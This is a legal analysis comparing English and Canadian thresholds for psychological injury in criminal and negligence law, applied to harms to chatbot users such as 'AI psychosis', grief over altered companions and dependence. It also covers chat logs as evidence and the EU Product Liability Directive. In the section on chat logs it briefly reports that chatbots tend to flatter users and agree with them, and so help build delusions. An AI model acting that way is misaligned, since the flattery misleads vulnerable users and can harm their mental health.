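Burstow is a much better guide than Ireland to where psychiatric injury begins, because the victim had a clear diagnosis. The symptoms in Ireland are harder to distinguish from those of great fear. The defendant in Ireland conceded that they amounted to psychiatric damage, so no court had to decide whether they did, and Lord Steyn called the psychiatrist's statement vague. The decision is still good law, according to LawTeacher's *R v Ireland and Burstow* (2018), a case summary for students updated in March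 2026.

### Chatbot users on either side of the line

A depressive disorder brought on by a chatbot would pass the diagnostic threshold, as the illness in Burstow did, and so would a psychotic disorder. Lord Steyn did not need to discuss psychosis because none of the victims had it, but he described neuroses as disturbances "of a lesser order", and it would be odd to count the lesser illness and exclude the more serious one. The informal label "AI psychosis" would not meet the threshold by itself.

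Symptoms alone do not establish psychiatric injury either. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* reports a survey of 20,847 people, in which those who used AI daily had 30 per cent higher odds of at least moderate depression. The survey measured symptoms and did not establish whether AI use had caused them. Some respondents surely had a depressive disorder, but a psychiatrist would have to assess them to determine which ones.

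Dev's six months of mild irritation are clearly not an injury under Chan-Fook, because irritation is an ordinary emotion however long it lasts. The Canadian definition, read literally, could not exclude his case.

Chloe's panic attack, which counted under the reading in JA, does not count here unless it is a symptom of a disorder. The closest comparison is probably *Reilly v Merseyside Regional Health Authority*, a negligence case about a couple in their sixties who suffered fear and shortness of breath when they were trapped in a hospital lift. The trial judge awarded them damages for a "psychological injury or illness", in a passage reproduced by BAILII, a free online library of judgments. He could not give it a psychiatric diagnosis but thought it severe enough. The headnote in Medical Law Reports (1995) classes their reactions as normal human emotions, with no recognised psychiatric injury.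 The trial judge had in effect applied a severity threshold to facts that did not meet the diagnostic one.

Martins felt abused and humiliated after a frightening interrogation, but this did not amount to bodily harm either. By the same standard, a user whom a chatbot insults, or even tells to die, has not suffered bodily harm unless an illness follows.

Grief is the hardest exclusion to accept, because people who lose an AI companion can suffer badly. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 posts on Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT. They compared posts from the 30 days before and after updates that changed how the chatbots behaved. Negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent on the Replika forum and from 20 to 33 per cent on the ChatGPT forum, and users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among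 posts expressing such loss, about 20 per cent on the Replika forum and 15 per cent on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

De Freitas warned that these were features of language, not clinical assessments. "Depressed" can mean an illness or a bad week, so the posts can't show how many of the writers would meet the diagnostic threshold. Most posts about loss did not mention mental health, and a person can grieve intensely without being ill. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) quotes a married man who deleted a role-playing app because it was taking up too much of his life, and afterwards felt "empty" and "broken". He may well have made the right decision, and his sadness alone is not a sign of illness.

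In *Vernon v Bosley (2)*, a 1996 civil case, the court treated pathological grief disorder as a recognisable psychiatric illness, distinct from normal grief. Psychiatrists now have an official diagnosis, prolonged grief disorder. According to the text reproduced by CISMeF, a medical terminology site, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, the ICD-11, defines it as a reaction to the death of somebody close, such as a partner, parent or child. A user who mourns a deleted chatbot for a year could have every other feature of the disorder and still not qualify, because no person has died. Another diagnosis, such as depression or an adjustment disorder (an excessive reaction to a stressful event), might fit instead.

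Dependence on a chatbot has no diagnosis of its own. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* notes this about addiction to social chatbots in its review of the research. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* explains that the ICD-11 recognises gambling and gaming disorders, while the American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM-5-TR, recognises gambling disorder and lists internet gaming disorder as needing more study.

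Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) interviewed a woman named Chen, who built a chatbot modelled on her ex-boyfriend on Doubao, an app owned by ByteDance. She exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it, and the chats became an addiction and made her cling harder to the past. When Doubao scrapped the feature in July 2026, after new Chinese rules on emotional dependence, she was overcome with grief and paid for a replacement on another platform. Unless she has a recognised illness that the article does not mention, neither her dependence nor her grief would probably count as bodily harm in England.

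*A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* defines dependence more strictly than Chen's own description does. It reserves the word for people with impaired control or functional harm, not everyone who is attached to a chatbot or uses one often. Someone who met that definition might meet a functional threshold but would still not meet the diagnostic one. Dependence may also result from illness rather than cause it. In one study of Chinese adolescents, described in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health.

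Because Lord Steyn tied the meaning of bodily harm to current science, what counts as bodily harm can change without any change in the law. Prolonged grief disorder entered the ICD-11 in 2018 and the DSM-5-TR in 2022. Young, Esagoff and colleagues note in *Prolonged Grief Disorder* that the ICD-11 requires six months of symptoms and the DSM-5-TR twelve. A widow who has had the symptoms for eight months could have the disorder under the ICD-11 but not under the DSM-5-TR. If psychiatrists one day recognise a chatbot-use disorder, people like Chen may suddenly meet the threshold, and an incident count based on diagnosis would jump even if users were no worse off.

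## The requirement of medical evidence

In Chan-Fook, the Court of Appeal would not let jurors decide without expert help whether a victim had a recognised psychiatric illness. Hobhouse said that the prosecution should call an expert whenever it relies on psychiatric injury and the defence has not admitted it. Jurors may not infer the injury from the general facts of the case, and without suitable expert evidence the judge must not put the question of psychiatric injury to them. A prosecutor therefore can't argue that Martins must have been psychologically injured because he climbed out of a second-floor window to get away.

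The rule follows from the diagnostic threshold. Most jurors can recognise fear, but few could say when misery becomes a depressive disorder. Hobhouse took from the civil cases the principle that experts decide whether a case meets the threshold. He expected this to cause little trouble. He thought such prosecutions would be "very few and far between", and he compared the task to deciding a plea of diminished responsibility, a partial defence to murder that turns on the defendant's mental condition.

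*R v Morris*, decided in October 1997, shows how strictly the Court of Appeal applied the rule in *Chan-Fook*. According to ICLR's law report entry, *R v Morris (Clarence)*, the victim blamed a stalker for pain, tension and sleeplessness. LCCSA's *R v Clarence Barrington Morris* (1997), a solicitors' association's note on the appeal, records that the trial judge did not allow the prosecution an adjournment to obtain psychiatric evidence. He let the jury decide without that evidence. According to Mental Health Law Online's *R v Morris*, this was an error of law, and he should have followed *Chan-Fook*.

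Jurors need little help to understand sleeplessness, but they needed an expert to tell them whether it was a symptom of an illness. Ben's own account of losing sleep for three weeks might satisfy the Canadian definition, but an English prosecutor would also need an expert to say that he had been ill.

### Three experts and a diary

In R v D (2006), also called R v Dhaliwal, the prosecution did consult experts, but its case still failed. D's wife killed herself on 22 February 2005. Evidence that emerged after her death suggested that D had abused her for years, mostly psychologically but sometimes physically. The sources were her relatives, police and medical records going back to 1994, a 1999 statement asking a court for protection from him, and a diary from her last five months. Six months before her death, she had gone to hospital after drinking heavily and trying to slit her wrists, and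 had blamed "family problems". On the evening she killed herself, D struck her on the forehead during an argument, and his bangle cut her.

Prosecutors charged D with manslaughter and with inflicting grievous bodily harm. They chose not to argue that the final blow had caused the victim's suicide, so the case depended on whether the abuse had caused her psychological harm that counted as bodily harm.

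They consulted three experts, none of whom had been able to interview Mrs D. Dr Roxanne Agnew-Davies, a clinical psychologist who specialised in the effects of domestic violence, found features of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, but not enough to diagnose either. She concluded that Mrs D had suffered a "psychological injury". The other two experts, both consultant psychiatrists, had more material to work from. Dr Gillian Mezey diagnosed a depressive disorder. Dr L. P. Chesterman could not identify any psychiatric illness, though he believed that D's treatment of his wife had affected her "psychological functioning".

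Because one expert made a firm diagnosis and two would not, the Crown conceded that no reasonable jury could be sure she had a recognised psychiatric illness. It argued instead that psychological injury short of illness could be bodily harm. Its barrister defined such injury as "impairment of a person's mental functioning", which comes close to a functional threshold, and said it was artificial to accept psychiatric injury as bodily harm but count only recognised illnesses. The trial judge ruled in March 2006 that the case could not go to a jury. In May the Court of Appeal agreed and ordered D's acquittal.

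The appeal judges regarded the matter as settled by precedent. Chan-Fook had required an identifiable condition, the House of Lords had adopted that requirement, and the civil courts had applied it consistently. The judges also thought that a looser test would make the meaning of "bodily harm" uncertain, and that conflicting medical opinion would add to the uncertainty. If the law kept to recognised illness, the lawyers on both sides would at least know what they had to deal with.

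The argument from precedent is strong, since the Court of Appeal cannot overrule the House of Lords. The argument about conflicting opinion fits the facts of the case badly. The experts disagreed about whether Mrs D had an illness, which is the question the court kept. They seem to have agreed that the abuse had damaged her psychologically, which is the question the court refused to ask. (Mezey had no need of the vaguer term, but D's own barrister accepted that every psychiatric illness involves psychological damage.)

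A defender of the ruling could reply that experts agree easily on a loose term because it commits them to little. Anyone who can't concentrate the day after a bad argument has some impairment of mental functioning. The Crown's test would have needed a minimum level of severity to separate injury from ordinary unhappiness, and experts who agreed that Mrs D was impaired might well have disagreed about how severely.

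The judges also said that if the Crown had relied on Mezey alone, the case would have gone ahead, subject to an unresolved argument about causation. The prosecution was therefore worse off with the two experts who disagreed than it would have been without them. But leaving them out might not have helped, because English prosecutors have to disclose evidence that undermines their case, and D's lawyers could have called both experts themselves.

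The Crown's concession is harder to understand, because juries often have to choose between experts, and jurors who had heard all three might have preferred Mezey. The court never ruled that they couldn't, since the Crown had already conceded the point. D is therefore good authority that psychological injury short of illness is not bodily harm in England, but it offers little support for the idea that a prosecution must fail whenever experts disagree.

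The judgment also contains some of the best evidence against the line it upholds between psychiatric illness and mere distress. In 1998 the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to English law, reported on liability for psychiatric illness and admitted that this distinction "is not clear". A doctor it consulted called the overlap between mental health and illness "so large a grey area" that diagnosis did not suit the legal purpose. Several consultees thought relying on the diagnostic manuals of the time, which did not always identify the people whose functioning was most impaired, would be unjust.

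D's barrister cited this report in arguing against any change, but it supports the Crown's case at least as well. If doctors can't reliably tell illness from distress, then the certainty the judges valued is mostly about which question to ask. The lawyers in D knew exactly what to ask, but the three experts disagreed.

### Proof without an expert

English judges are much less likely to require expert evidence of psychological harm once a defendant has pleaded guilty or been convicted. In R v Chall (2019), the Court of Appeal considered five cases in which the sentencing judge had found "severe psychological harm", mostly based on the victims' own written statements. According to Crimeline's *Chall & Others*, the court held that a judge who makes this finding is assessing the crime's effect on the victim, not diagnosing an illness, and usually doesn't need an expert to do it. The court also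 rejected the idea of giving judges a checklist of symptoms. The harm must still be significantly greater than the crime would normally cause.

A recent example is the Court of Appeal's *R v Alan Putland* (2026). Putland admitted stalking the woman he had lived with for 20 years, with late-night calls, unwanted visits and a dating profile in her name. His lawyer complained that the judge had put the harm in the highest category without expert evidence. The court refused permission to appeal because the woman's two statements and the nature of the stalking were ample evidence of very serious distress.

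A judge could therefore lengthen a stalker's sentence partly because of sleeplessness, on the victim's word alone, although the jury in Morris should not have considered that kind of sleeplessness without an expert. The two positions are consistent, because the jury in Morris had to decide whether the victim had an illness, while a sentencing judge decides how much the victim suffered. But they show that English courts think people without medical training can assess psychological harm; the courts need an expert in cases like Morris because they chose a diagnostic threshold.

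Canada has no diagnostic threshold for bodily harm, and its courts can find bodily harm without expert or medical evidence. The Court of Appeal for Saskatchewan stated this rule in general terms in Merasty, but its explanation was about visible injuries. It pointed out that nobody needs medical training to describe a bruise or a cut, or to say that a man was unconscious. A depressive disorder is harder to recognize without medical training, so someone could accept the court's reasoning and still want a psychiatrist's evidence when the harm is purely mental.

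In T.F., Judge Gorin of the Youth Justice Court of the Northwest Territories held that a court may find purely psychological harm from agreed facts, the victim's evidence or the evidence of other non-expert witnesses. But he was passing sentence, when, as he noted, the rules of evidence are somewhat relaxed, and neither lawyer disputed what the girl had written about her feelings. A contested trial, where a defence lawyer could cross-examine her about how upset she had been, would have been a harder test of the rule.

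Under McDonnell, Canadian prosecutors still have to prove harm to the particular victim, because presuming harm would relieve the Crown of part of its burden of proof. The Supreme Court distinguished this requirement from the rule for a *threat* of sexual assault, which can be a threat of bodily harm because psychological harm is so likely to follow. If a court applied the same approach to chatbots, evidence that a conversation would disturb most people would not prove that it had injured a particular user.

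Medical evidence can also matter where the law does not require it. Wagners, a Canadian law firm, describes a civil claim by a paramedic who had kept working and sought no treatment for his anger and frustration. The claim failed, and the appeal court pointed to the lack of medical evidence. A chatbot user who struggles on without telling anyone might face the same difficulty, even in a court that doesn't require a diagnosis.

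### The diagnostic status of AI psychosis

Kumari and Otermans (2026) confirm in *Chatbot psychosis* that no formal diagnostic system recognises "AI psychosis", so an expert in an English case about a chatbot could not give it as a diagnosis. But a user who meets the criteria for an existing disorder still has a recognised illness, even if newspapers call it "AI psychosis".

Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, consider whether the condition deserves its own diagnosis. They suggest that some episodes may fit an existing ICD-11 diagnosis, acute and transient psychotic disorder, and that others may be a worsening of a severe mental illness the person already had. The first diagnosis won't suit everyone, because it requires psychosis to reach its full severity within two weeks, and most of the reported cases began with everyday use and developed gradually. It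 might fit the woman who spent three weeks convinced that her colleagues were plotting against her, if the conviction came on quickly and a psychiatrist judged it delusional.

The reported cases differ from textbook psychosis. Delusions are by far the most common symptom, and hallucinations are rare. Users often withdraw from other people but talk intensively with the chatbot, so they have redirected their social life more than lost interest in it. Some willingly let the chatbot make their decisions, whereas patients with classic delusions of control feel that something is controlling them. The chatbot also helps to build the delusion, unlike the radios and televisions that other patients have had delusions about. This description comes from press stories and individual case reports, and Au Yeung and colleagues do not offer it as diagnostic criteria.

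They think a separate diagnosis could help clinicians spot cases and give researchers an agreed definition, but they are wary of creating one too soon. Dramatic cases are more likely to reach journalists, and nobody knows how many people use chatbots just as intensively without apparent harm. The name also implies that the chatbot caused the psychosis, when it may only have supplied the content of delusions that the person would have developed anyway.

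This last problem is the most serious for a court. If psychiatrists adopted a diagnosis whose definition included causation by a chatbot, an expert who made that diagnosis would also be giving an opinion on what caused the illness, and a jury could easily miss that. With an existing diagnosis, such as a depressive or psychotic disorder, the expert can establish the injury and leave the cause to be argued separately.

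The loose use of the term "AI psychosis" is another good reason to want expert evidence. According to Au Yeung and colleagues, people may already be applying the term to mania without psychotic symptoms and to intense emotional dependence. Its use in a complaint is therefore weak evidence that the user had delusions. A psychiatrist is better placed to determine whether they did than a judge or a company's safety team.

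### Users who never see a psychiatrist

The English rule requires expert evidence at trial but does not require a diagnosis at the time of the injury. A user who saw no doctor at the time can still see one later, but the symptoms may have disappeared by then. If the woman whose fear lasted three weeks saw a psychiatrist a year after she recovered, the psychiatrist would have to rely on her memory and on anyone who had noticed the change in her.

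Her memory may also have changed. Au Yeung and colleagues warn that people may come to interpret their experiences through a label they found online or one a chatbot suggested. If she has since read about AI psychosis, she may honestly describe those three weeks differently than she would have at the time.

Access to psychiatry is uneven. Kumari and Otermans suggest that people with less access to mental health support may rely more on chatbots, and that younger adults who are lonely or stressed may be more inclined to use a chatbot and less inclined to use mental health services. If so, the people most exposed to the risk are among the least likely to have medical records. In a prosecution, the state can arrange for a psychiatrist to examine them. A person who sues usually has to find their own expert, and someone who sends a short report to an incident database will rarely have one.

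Requiring a diagnosis could greatly change a count of incidents. Suppose that in each of two cities, 100 people develop a psychiatric illness after heavy chatbot use, but 60 see a psychiatrist in the first city and only 20 do in the second. A database that accepted only diagnosed cases would record three times as much harm in the first city. If the second city then opened a clinic, its recorded harm would rise, and people might conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous there.

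An expert cannot examine a user who has died. D shows that an expert can still make a diagnosis, and that a court may accept it as sufficient to go to a jury. It also shows how easily such a diagnosis can be disputed. The experts had a diary covering the last five months of Mrs D's life, yet the two psychiatrists, who had even more material, reached opposite conclusions.

### What chat logs can add

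A chat log resembles Mrs D's diary, and in some respects it is better evidence. It can show what the user wrote and when, including whole nights without sleep, and it was written before anyone thought of a lawsuit. It also contains the chatbot's messages, so a psychiatrist can see whether a strange belief came from the user or the chatbot, and how it grew.

Au Yeung and colleagues want clinicians to take what they call a technological history. Clinicians would ask which systems a patient uses, for how long and at what times of day, whether the chatbot has influenced any important beliefs, and how the patient copes without it. If the patient agrees, they would also read transcripts. For serious incidents, Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that secure logs could serve like an aircraft's flight recorder, though they acknowledge that storing such intimate conversations raises significant privacy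 concerns.

The main weakness of a log is that it may not show whether a belief is a delusion. The DSM-5-TR defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in the light of conflicting evidence. But chatbots tend to flatter users and agree with them, and a chatbot that always agrees never supplies conflicting evidence. A user might write thousands of messages about having discovered a new law of physics, and the log would not show whether a sceptical friend could have talked him out of it. A relative who tried to change his mind may provide better evidence on this point than the entire log. If the chatbot did challenge him and he dismissed every objection, the log becomes much stronger evidence.

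Chat logs can mislead in other ways too. The user may have been writing fiction or testing the system. Au Yeung and colleagues describe users who adopt the chatbot's own way of jumping between ideas, so rambling, loosely connected messages may not be a sign of disordered thinking. A log may also contain nothing about drugs, earlier illnesses or whether the user was still going to work, all of which a psychiatrist would ask about.

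OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, but Au Yeung and colleagues caution that they cannot tell whether these users have psychosis. A psychiatrist with only one user's transcript would often be unable to tell either.

D does not prevent an expert from diagnosing someone she has never met. Mezey did so, and the judges would have let a jury hear the case on her evidence. But she had far more than the diary, and an expert in a chatbot case would also want medical records and accounts from people who knew the user. A careful psychiatrist who has only the chat log may be unable to say more than that the messages are consistent with an illness. Agnew-Davies said something close to this about Mrs D's diary, and it would not be enough in an English criminal court. Someone compiling incident reports could still use the log to record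 the beliefs the user expressed, the hours of use and any mention of lost sleep or missed work, and leave the diagnosis blank.

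## The Canadian negligence test that needs no diagnosis

Canadian judges can also recognize a mental injury in a negligence case without a diagnosis. The claimant must show that the injury was serious and lasting, and much of the evidence is about what the person can no longer do. This functional threshold comes from two Supreme Court of Canada decisions, the first of which went against a claimant who had a diagnosis.

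### Flies in a bottle of water

Waddah Mustapha was replacing an empty bottle of drinking water when he saw a dead fly, and part of another, in the unopened new one. Nobody had drunk from it, but he became obsessed with what it could have done to his family's health, and he developed a major depressive disorder with a phobia and anxiety. He sued the supplier, Culligan. According to a digest of the Supreme Court of Canada's *Mustapha v. Culligan of Canada Ltd* (2008), the trial judge found his reaction "objectively bizarre" but awarded him $341,775. The Ontario Court of Appeal reversed that decision, and the Supreme Court dismissed his appeal.

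Chief Justice McLachlin declined to give a complete definition of mental injury, but she required a disturbance that is "serious and prolonged" and goes beyond the worries and irritations that everyone has to put up with. Upset, disgust and agitation that fall short of this are not injuries. Hobhouse had excluded similar emotions in Chan-Fook, but he required a clinical condition, while McLachlin looked at how bad the disturbance was and how long it lasted. She also said that personal injury "connotes serious trauma or illness", so defendants could still argue that a claimant needed a recognised illness.

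Mustapha met this standard easily, but he lost because his injury was not reasonably foreseeable, as the passages reproduced in Basman Rose Law's *Dead Fly in Culligan's Bottle of Water* (2009) explain. He had to show that seeing the flies could foreseeably cause serious injury to a person of "ordinary fortitude", or normal resilience. The medical experts called his reactions "highly unusual" and "very individual", and nobody had asked them how an ordinary person would have reacted. Culligan did not have to pay him, even though its carelessness had in fact made him ill.

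The requirement of ordinary fortitude has limits. If a mental injury to an ordinary person was foreseeable, the thin-skull rule applies, and the defendant must pay for the claimant's full injury even if it is much worse than anyone expected. McLachlin added that courts need not apply the requirement strictly when the defendant actually knew that the claimant was unusually sensitive. Culligan did not know this about Mustapha. A chatbot company may have a user's description of his bipolar disorder on its servers, though it is debatable whether a company "knows" everything people type into its product.

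A count of injuries from bottled water should include Mustapha's, because his illness was real and the water caused it. The court's reason for refusing him damages doesn't change either fact.

### A changed man

Mohsen Saadati was in five road accidents between 2003 and 2009. In the second, on 5 July 2005, a Hummer driven by Grant Moorhead hit his tractor-truck. Moorhead admitted liability but disputed the damages. By the trial, Saadati was mentally incompetent and could not testify. A psychiatrist's diagnosis did not help him. The issues listed in the Supreme Court of Canada's case file, *Mohsen Saadati, by his Litigation Guardian, Sara Zarei v. Grant Iain Moorhead*, suggest this was because the psychiatrist's report had lost its factual basis without his testimony.

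The trial judge rejected the claim of physical injury and did not accept that the psychiatrist's evidence proved a psychological one. But he believed Saadati's friends and family, who said his personality had changed for the worse after the accident, and in 2014 he awarded $100,000 for psychological injury. The British Columbia Court of Appeal reversed the award the next year because no expert evidence established a medically recognised condition. The court also thought the judge had decided the case on a ground Saadati had not raised. In his written claim, he had mentioned only symptoms such as headaches, fatigue and sleeplessness, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault.

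In June 2017, the Supreme Court of Canada (2017) restored the $100,000 award. It held that Moorhead had enough notice of the claim, and that claimants don't have to prove a recognised psychiatric illness to recover damages for mental injury.

The case is a much better guide to what counts as an injury than to what caused one. Saadati had been in chronic pain since the first accident, and the trial judge could not separate the mental injury caused by the second from any caused by the third.

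### Unequal protection

Justice Brown, who wrote the judgment, argued that a diagnostic threshold treats mentally injured people worse than physically injured people. A man who hurts his back in a collision does not have to show that his condition fits a medical classification. Requiring this of a woman whose mind is injured in the same collision gives her less protection, and Brown could find no principled reason for the difference. He also thought that doctors need an accurate diagnosis to treat a patient, but a judge needs to know what the symptoms are and how they affect the claimant's life. A careless driver also does not have to foresee a particular illness, only an injury.

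*The Dawning of the Social Model* (Levesque and Malhotra, 2019) connects *Saadati* with a wider change in how people think about disability. The older medical model treats disability as an impairment or disease, while the social model treats it as something society creates and tries to remove the barriers that cause it. The connection seems loose, because a judge who applies *Saadati* still looks for an impairment in the claimant.

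The equality that Brown defended is only partial. In the passages reproduced in BC Injury Law's *Supreme Court of Canada*, he accepts that mental injury is often harder to see than a cut or a broken bone, and that claimants must show much more than upset because there is "no legally cognizable right to happiness". A person can ordinarily sue over a cut that heals in ten days, but probably not over acute distress that lasts as long. Brown replied that this isn't unequal treatment, because "mental injury" means a serious and prolonged disturbance. But an English judge could defend the diagnostic threshold in the same way. York University's commentary *Mustapha v. Culligan of Canada Ltd* (2008) had already criticized the ordinary fortitude test as hard to reconcile with treating mental and physical injury alike.

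Brown's point about the purpose of diagnosis is stronger. Damages are meant to make up for a person's loss, and the seriousness and length of a disturbance measure that loss at least roughly. A diagnosis measures it less well, because two people with the same diagnosis can lead very different lives.

Brown suggested judging whether a disturbance is serious enough by how badly it impaired the claimant's thinking and participation in daily activities, how long the impairment lasted, and the nature and effect of any treatment. Expert evidence often helps with these questions, and claimants without it risk losing, but the law does not require it. A judge may count the lack of a diagnosis against a claimant but can't decide the case on that alone. The defendant may also call an expert to testify that the accident could not have caused any mental injury.

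### Anger that did not stop a man working

Craig Bothwell's case shows a limit of the Canadian test, because the paramedic's claim failed partly for lack of medical evidence. He had Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, and went into hospital for surgery in September 2011. *Mere psychological upset not sufficient for mental injury claim* (Dino, 2023) reports that staff mistakenly gave him heparin, a blood thinner, which caused massive internal bleeding. He alleged nightmares, anxiety, depression and other psychological harm. According to BLG's *Court of Appeal confirms factors for determining compensable mental injury* (2023), the only evidence of psychological injury at trial came from the plaintiffs.

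The Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed the action in 2023. Siskinds' *Are feelings of frustration and anger compensable in medical malpractice* notes that Bothwell acknowledged his feelings did not interfere with his job, and that there was no evidence he had sought treatment. The court held that anger and frustration "without more" are evidence of "psychological upset, not injury", so the persistence of his feelings was not enough to establish injury.

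The court did not require medical evidence from Bothwell. Mukherjee-Gothi (2023) explains in *What is a compensable mental injury* that courts will accept evidence from friends and family. Saadati could not testify at his trial, but he won because other people described how he had changed. Bothwell may have been just as unhappy, but the court had too little evidence of how his unhappiness had affected him.

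The civil threshold is in some ways higher than Canada's criminal one. The girl's written account of her distress was enough for bodily harm in T.F., and Chloe's panic attack could be enough on the reading in JA. But the panic attack could not be a mental injury in negligence, however severe, because it was not prolonged. A writer who refers to "the Canadian test" for psychological harm therefore needs to specify whether it is the civil or the criminal one.

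### The case for the English rule

English civil courts still require a recognised psychiatric illness. So do courts in some other Commonwealth countries, and McCarthy Tétrault wondered whether *Saadati* would influence them. The main arguments for keeping the rule are that it makes the law more certain and limits the number of claims.

The judges in R v D valued certainty, though the three experts in the case disagreed about the diagnosis. The functional threshold is also uncertain, since "serious" and "prolonged" have no fixed minimum, but it often depends on facts that ordinary witnesses can establish. For example, a man's colleagues know whether he came to work, even if they don't know whether he had a depressive disorder.

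The better argument for requiring a diagnosis is that it limits claims. The full title of TheCourt.ca's *SCC Makes Promising Move Towards Destigmatizing Mental Harm* includes the question of whether *Saadati* will "Unleash the Spectre of Indeterminate Liability", meaning liability to an unpredictable number of people for unpredictable sums. The Supreme Court answered that the other elements of negligence should be enough to prevent this, according to the summary in Law Times' *No necessary relationship between reasonably foreseeable mental injury and diagnostic classification*. Mustapha's case supports the court, because his claim would have met a diagnostic threshold but failed on foreseeability.

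But foreseeability mainly excludes unusual reactions. If a company carelessly released a chatbot that predictably harmed people of normal resilience, the ordinary fortitude requirement would not bar any of their claims, and there could be a great many. Requiring a diagnosis would reduce the number, but somewhat arbitrarily, because it would exclude badly impaired people who had no diagnosis and keep mildly affected people who had one. Requiring a minimum level of impairment seems a fairer way to limit claims.

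The two thresholds also overlap more than this dispute suggests. Psychiatric Times explains that most diagnoses in the American manual require both a characteristic group of symptoms and clinically significant distress or impairment, so many people with a diagnosis will also meet a functional threshold. A single disabling symptom, such as severe insomnia, can meet the functional threshold without amounting to a disorder, and people with a diagnosis can fall short of that threshold if they are in great distress but carry on much as before.

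### A drop from what?

The psychologist Amanda Heath defines psychological harm as "a sustained drop in stable functioning, negatively impacting wellbeing", which is close to the Canadian test. Magda Osman, a professor at the University of Leeds, recommends this definition in a 2025 article republished by Inforrm, a media law blog, and suggests grading severity by how long recovery takes. She points out that psychologists have no standard measure of psychological harm, and counts 17 tools for cyberbullying alone.

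Heath's definition needs a baseline to measure the drop against. For a chatbot user, this would mean information about the user's sleep, work or school, relationships and health before heavy use began. Chat logs can't supply it because they start when the user starts chatting, though a long period of light use beforehand might help. Attendance records, medical notes and relatives are better sources. Saadati's friends and family gave the court this kind of before-and-after comparison.

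The baseline needs more than one earlier measurement to show the trend, because many people turn to a chatbot when their lives are already getting worse. Suppose a student attends ten classes a week in September, eight in October, and six in November, when she starts using a chatbot heavily. Her attendance has dropped by four since September, but if she had kept losing two a month, she would have reached six without the chatbot.

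The word "stable" is hard to apply to people whose functioning was never stable, such as those with recurrent depression. It also fits children badly, because a fourteen-year-old who stops making friends may function as well as she did at twelve and still fall behind others her age. She should be compared with her peers as well as with her earlier self. "Wellbeing" can't just mean how the user feels, because a man in a manic episode may feel wonderful while he empties his bank account.

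Osman would also require evidence of cause and independent corroboration, including psychiatric assessment tools and signs such as substance abuse or self-harm. Those standards suit a lawsuit, but an incident database that adopted them would face most of the difficulties of the medical-evidence requirement again.

### Questions about a chatbot user

Brown's factors and Heath's baseline can be turned into questions that don't require a clinician. An older version of the American disability rules is a useful model for the details. The Social Security Administration (2017) graded mental impairments by their effect on daily living, social functioning, concentration and "episodes of decompensation" (periods when a person's condition worsens and they stop coping). It applied these criteria only to people with a medically determinable impairment, but the questions make sense without that requirement.

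1. What was the user's life like in the months before heavy use began, and was it already getting worse?
2. Which everyday activities, such as sleeping, eating, paying bills or looking after children, has the user stopped doing or found much harder?
3. Has the user missed work or school, or withdrawn from people they used to see? Hours spent with the chatbot are not enough by themselves.
4. Has the user's thinking changed? Examples include being unable to concentrate, or making a major decision because of a belief that other people find plainly false.
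5. When did each change begin and end, and did it come and go?
6. Did the user seek treatment, and did it help? A "no" should count for little if the user could not easily get any.
7. Who or what supports the user's account? A relative, an employer or an attendance record could all do so.

These questions don't cover whether the chatbot caused the change. A log should record that separately. Otherwise, doubts about cause will affect decisions about whether anyone was hurt.

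Coders still need a cut-off for the answers. The Social Security Administration defined a "marked" limitation as more than moderate but less than extreme. A single impaired activity could be enough if the interference was serious. Coders of an incident log might count anyone with at least one marked limitation lasting two weeks. The two-week period is arbitrary, but they could apply it consistently.

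Under that rule, the woman who feared her colleagues for three weeks counts as harmed because she stopped going to work. Ana, Chloe and Dev do not. Ben's case depends on how much three weeks of poor sleep disrupted his daily life. A woman grieving for an altered companion counts if she can no longer manage her job or her household, and nobody has to decide whether her grief is an illness.

The rule is hardest on people who keep going because they have to. A single mother who can't afford a day off may look less impaired than a student who can stay in bed, even if she is suffering more. This is why the question about everyday activities includes activities that have become much harder, though other people can't easily see the extra effort.

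Short reports will leave many of the questions unanswered. Coders should mark those answers "unknown" instead of "no", since a user who never mentions work in the transcript may have stopped going.

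## How recent statutes on online services and AI define psychological harm

Judges developed the tests in Chan-Fook and Saadati from the facts before them, whereas legislators can write a definition to suit a purpose. Recent laws on software, online services and AI treat psychological harm very differently. Some require medically recognised damage, while others impose duties without mentioning harm at all. The laws also differ in who must prove what, which often matters more than the adjective used to describe the harm.

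### A diagnosis for defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, comes closest to the English rule. It makes manufacturers pay for damage that their defective products cause, even if they were not careless. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The damage it covers includes "death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health".

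A recital, one of the numbered explanations that precede the binding articles, is stricter. It describes damage that is "medically recognised and medically certified", affects the victim's general state of health and could require therapy or medical treatment. It also refers courts to the ICD, among other things. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital can't add a condition that the articles lack, so it is unclear whether a claimant needs a doctor's certificate or only convincing evidence of a condition that doctors would recognise. The answer would matter to the woman who feared her colleagues for three weeks and recovered without seeing a clinician.

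The recital also limits psychological harm to damage that "could require therapy", which English criminal law does not. A mild disorder that no doctor would treat could be a recognised psychiatric illness under Chan-Fook and still fall short of the recital's standard.

Under the Directive, distress without an illness can't be the basis of a claim, but it can increase the award once a claimant has proved an injury, if national law allows compensation for non-material losses such as pain and suffering. The Directive doesn't change other national rules on liability, so somebody without a diagnosis may still be able to sue for negligence.

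The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume the causal link if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the claimant need only show that it is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. None of them covers the damage, so the claimant must still prove a medically recognised injury.

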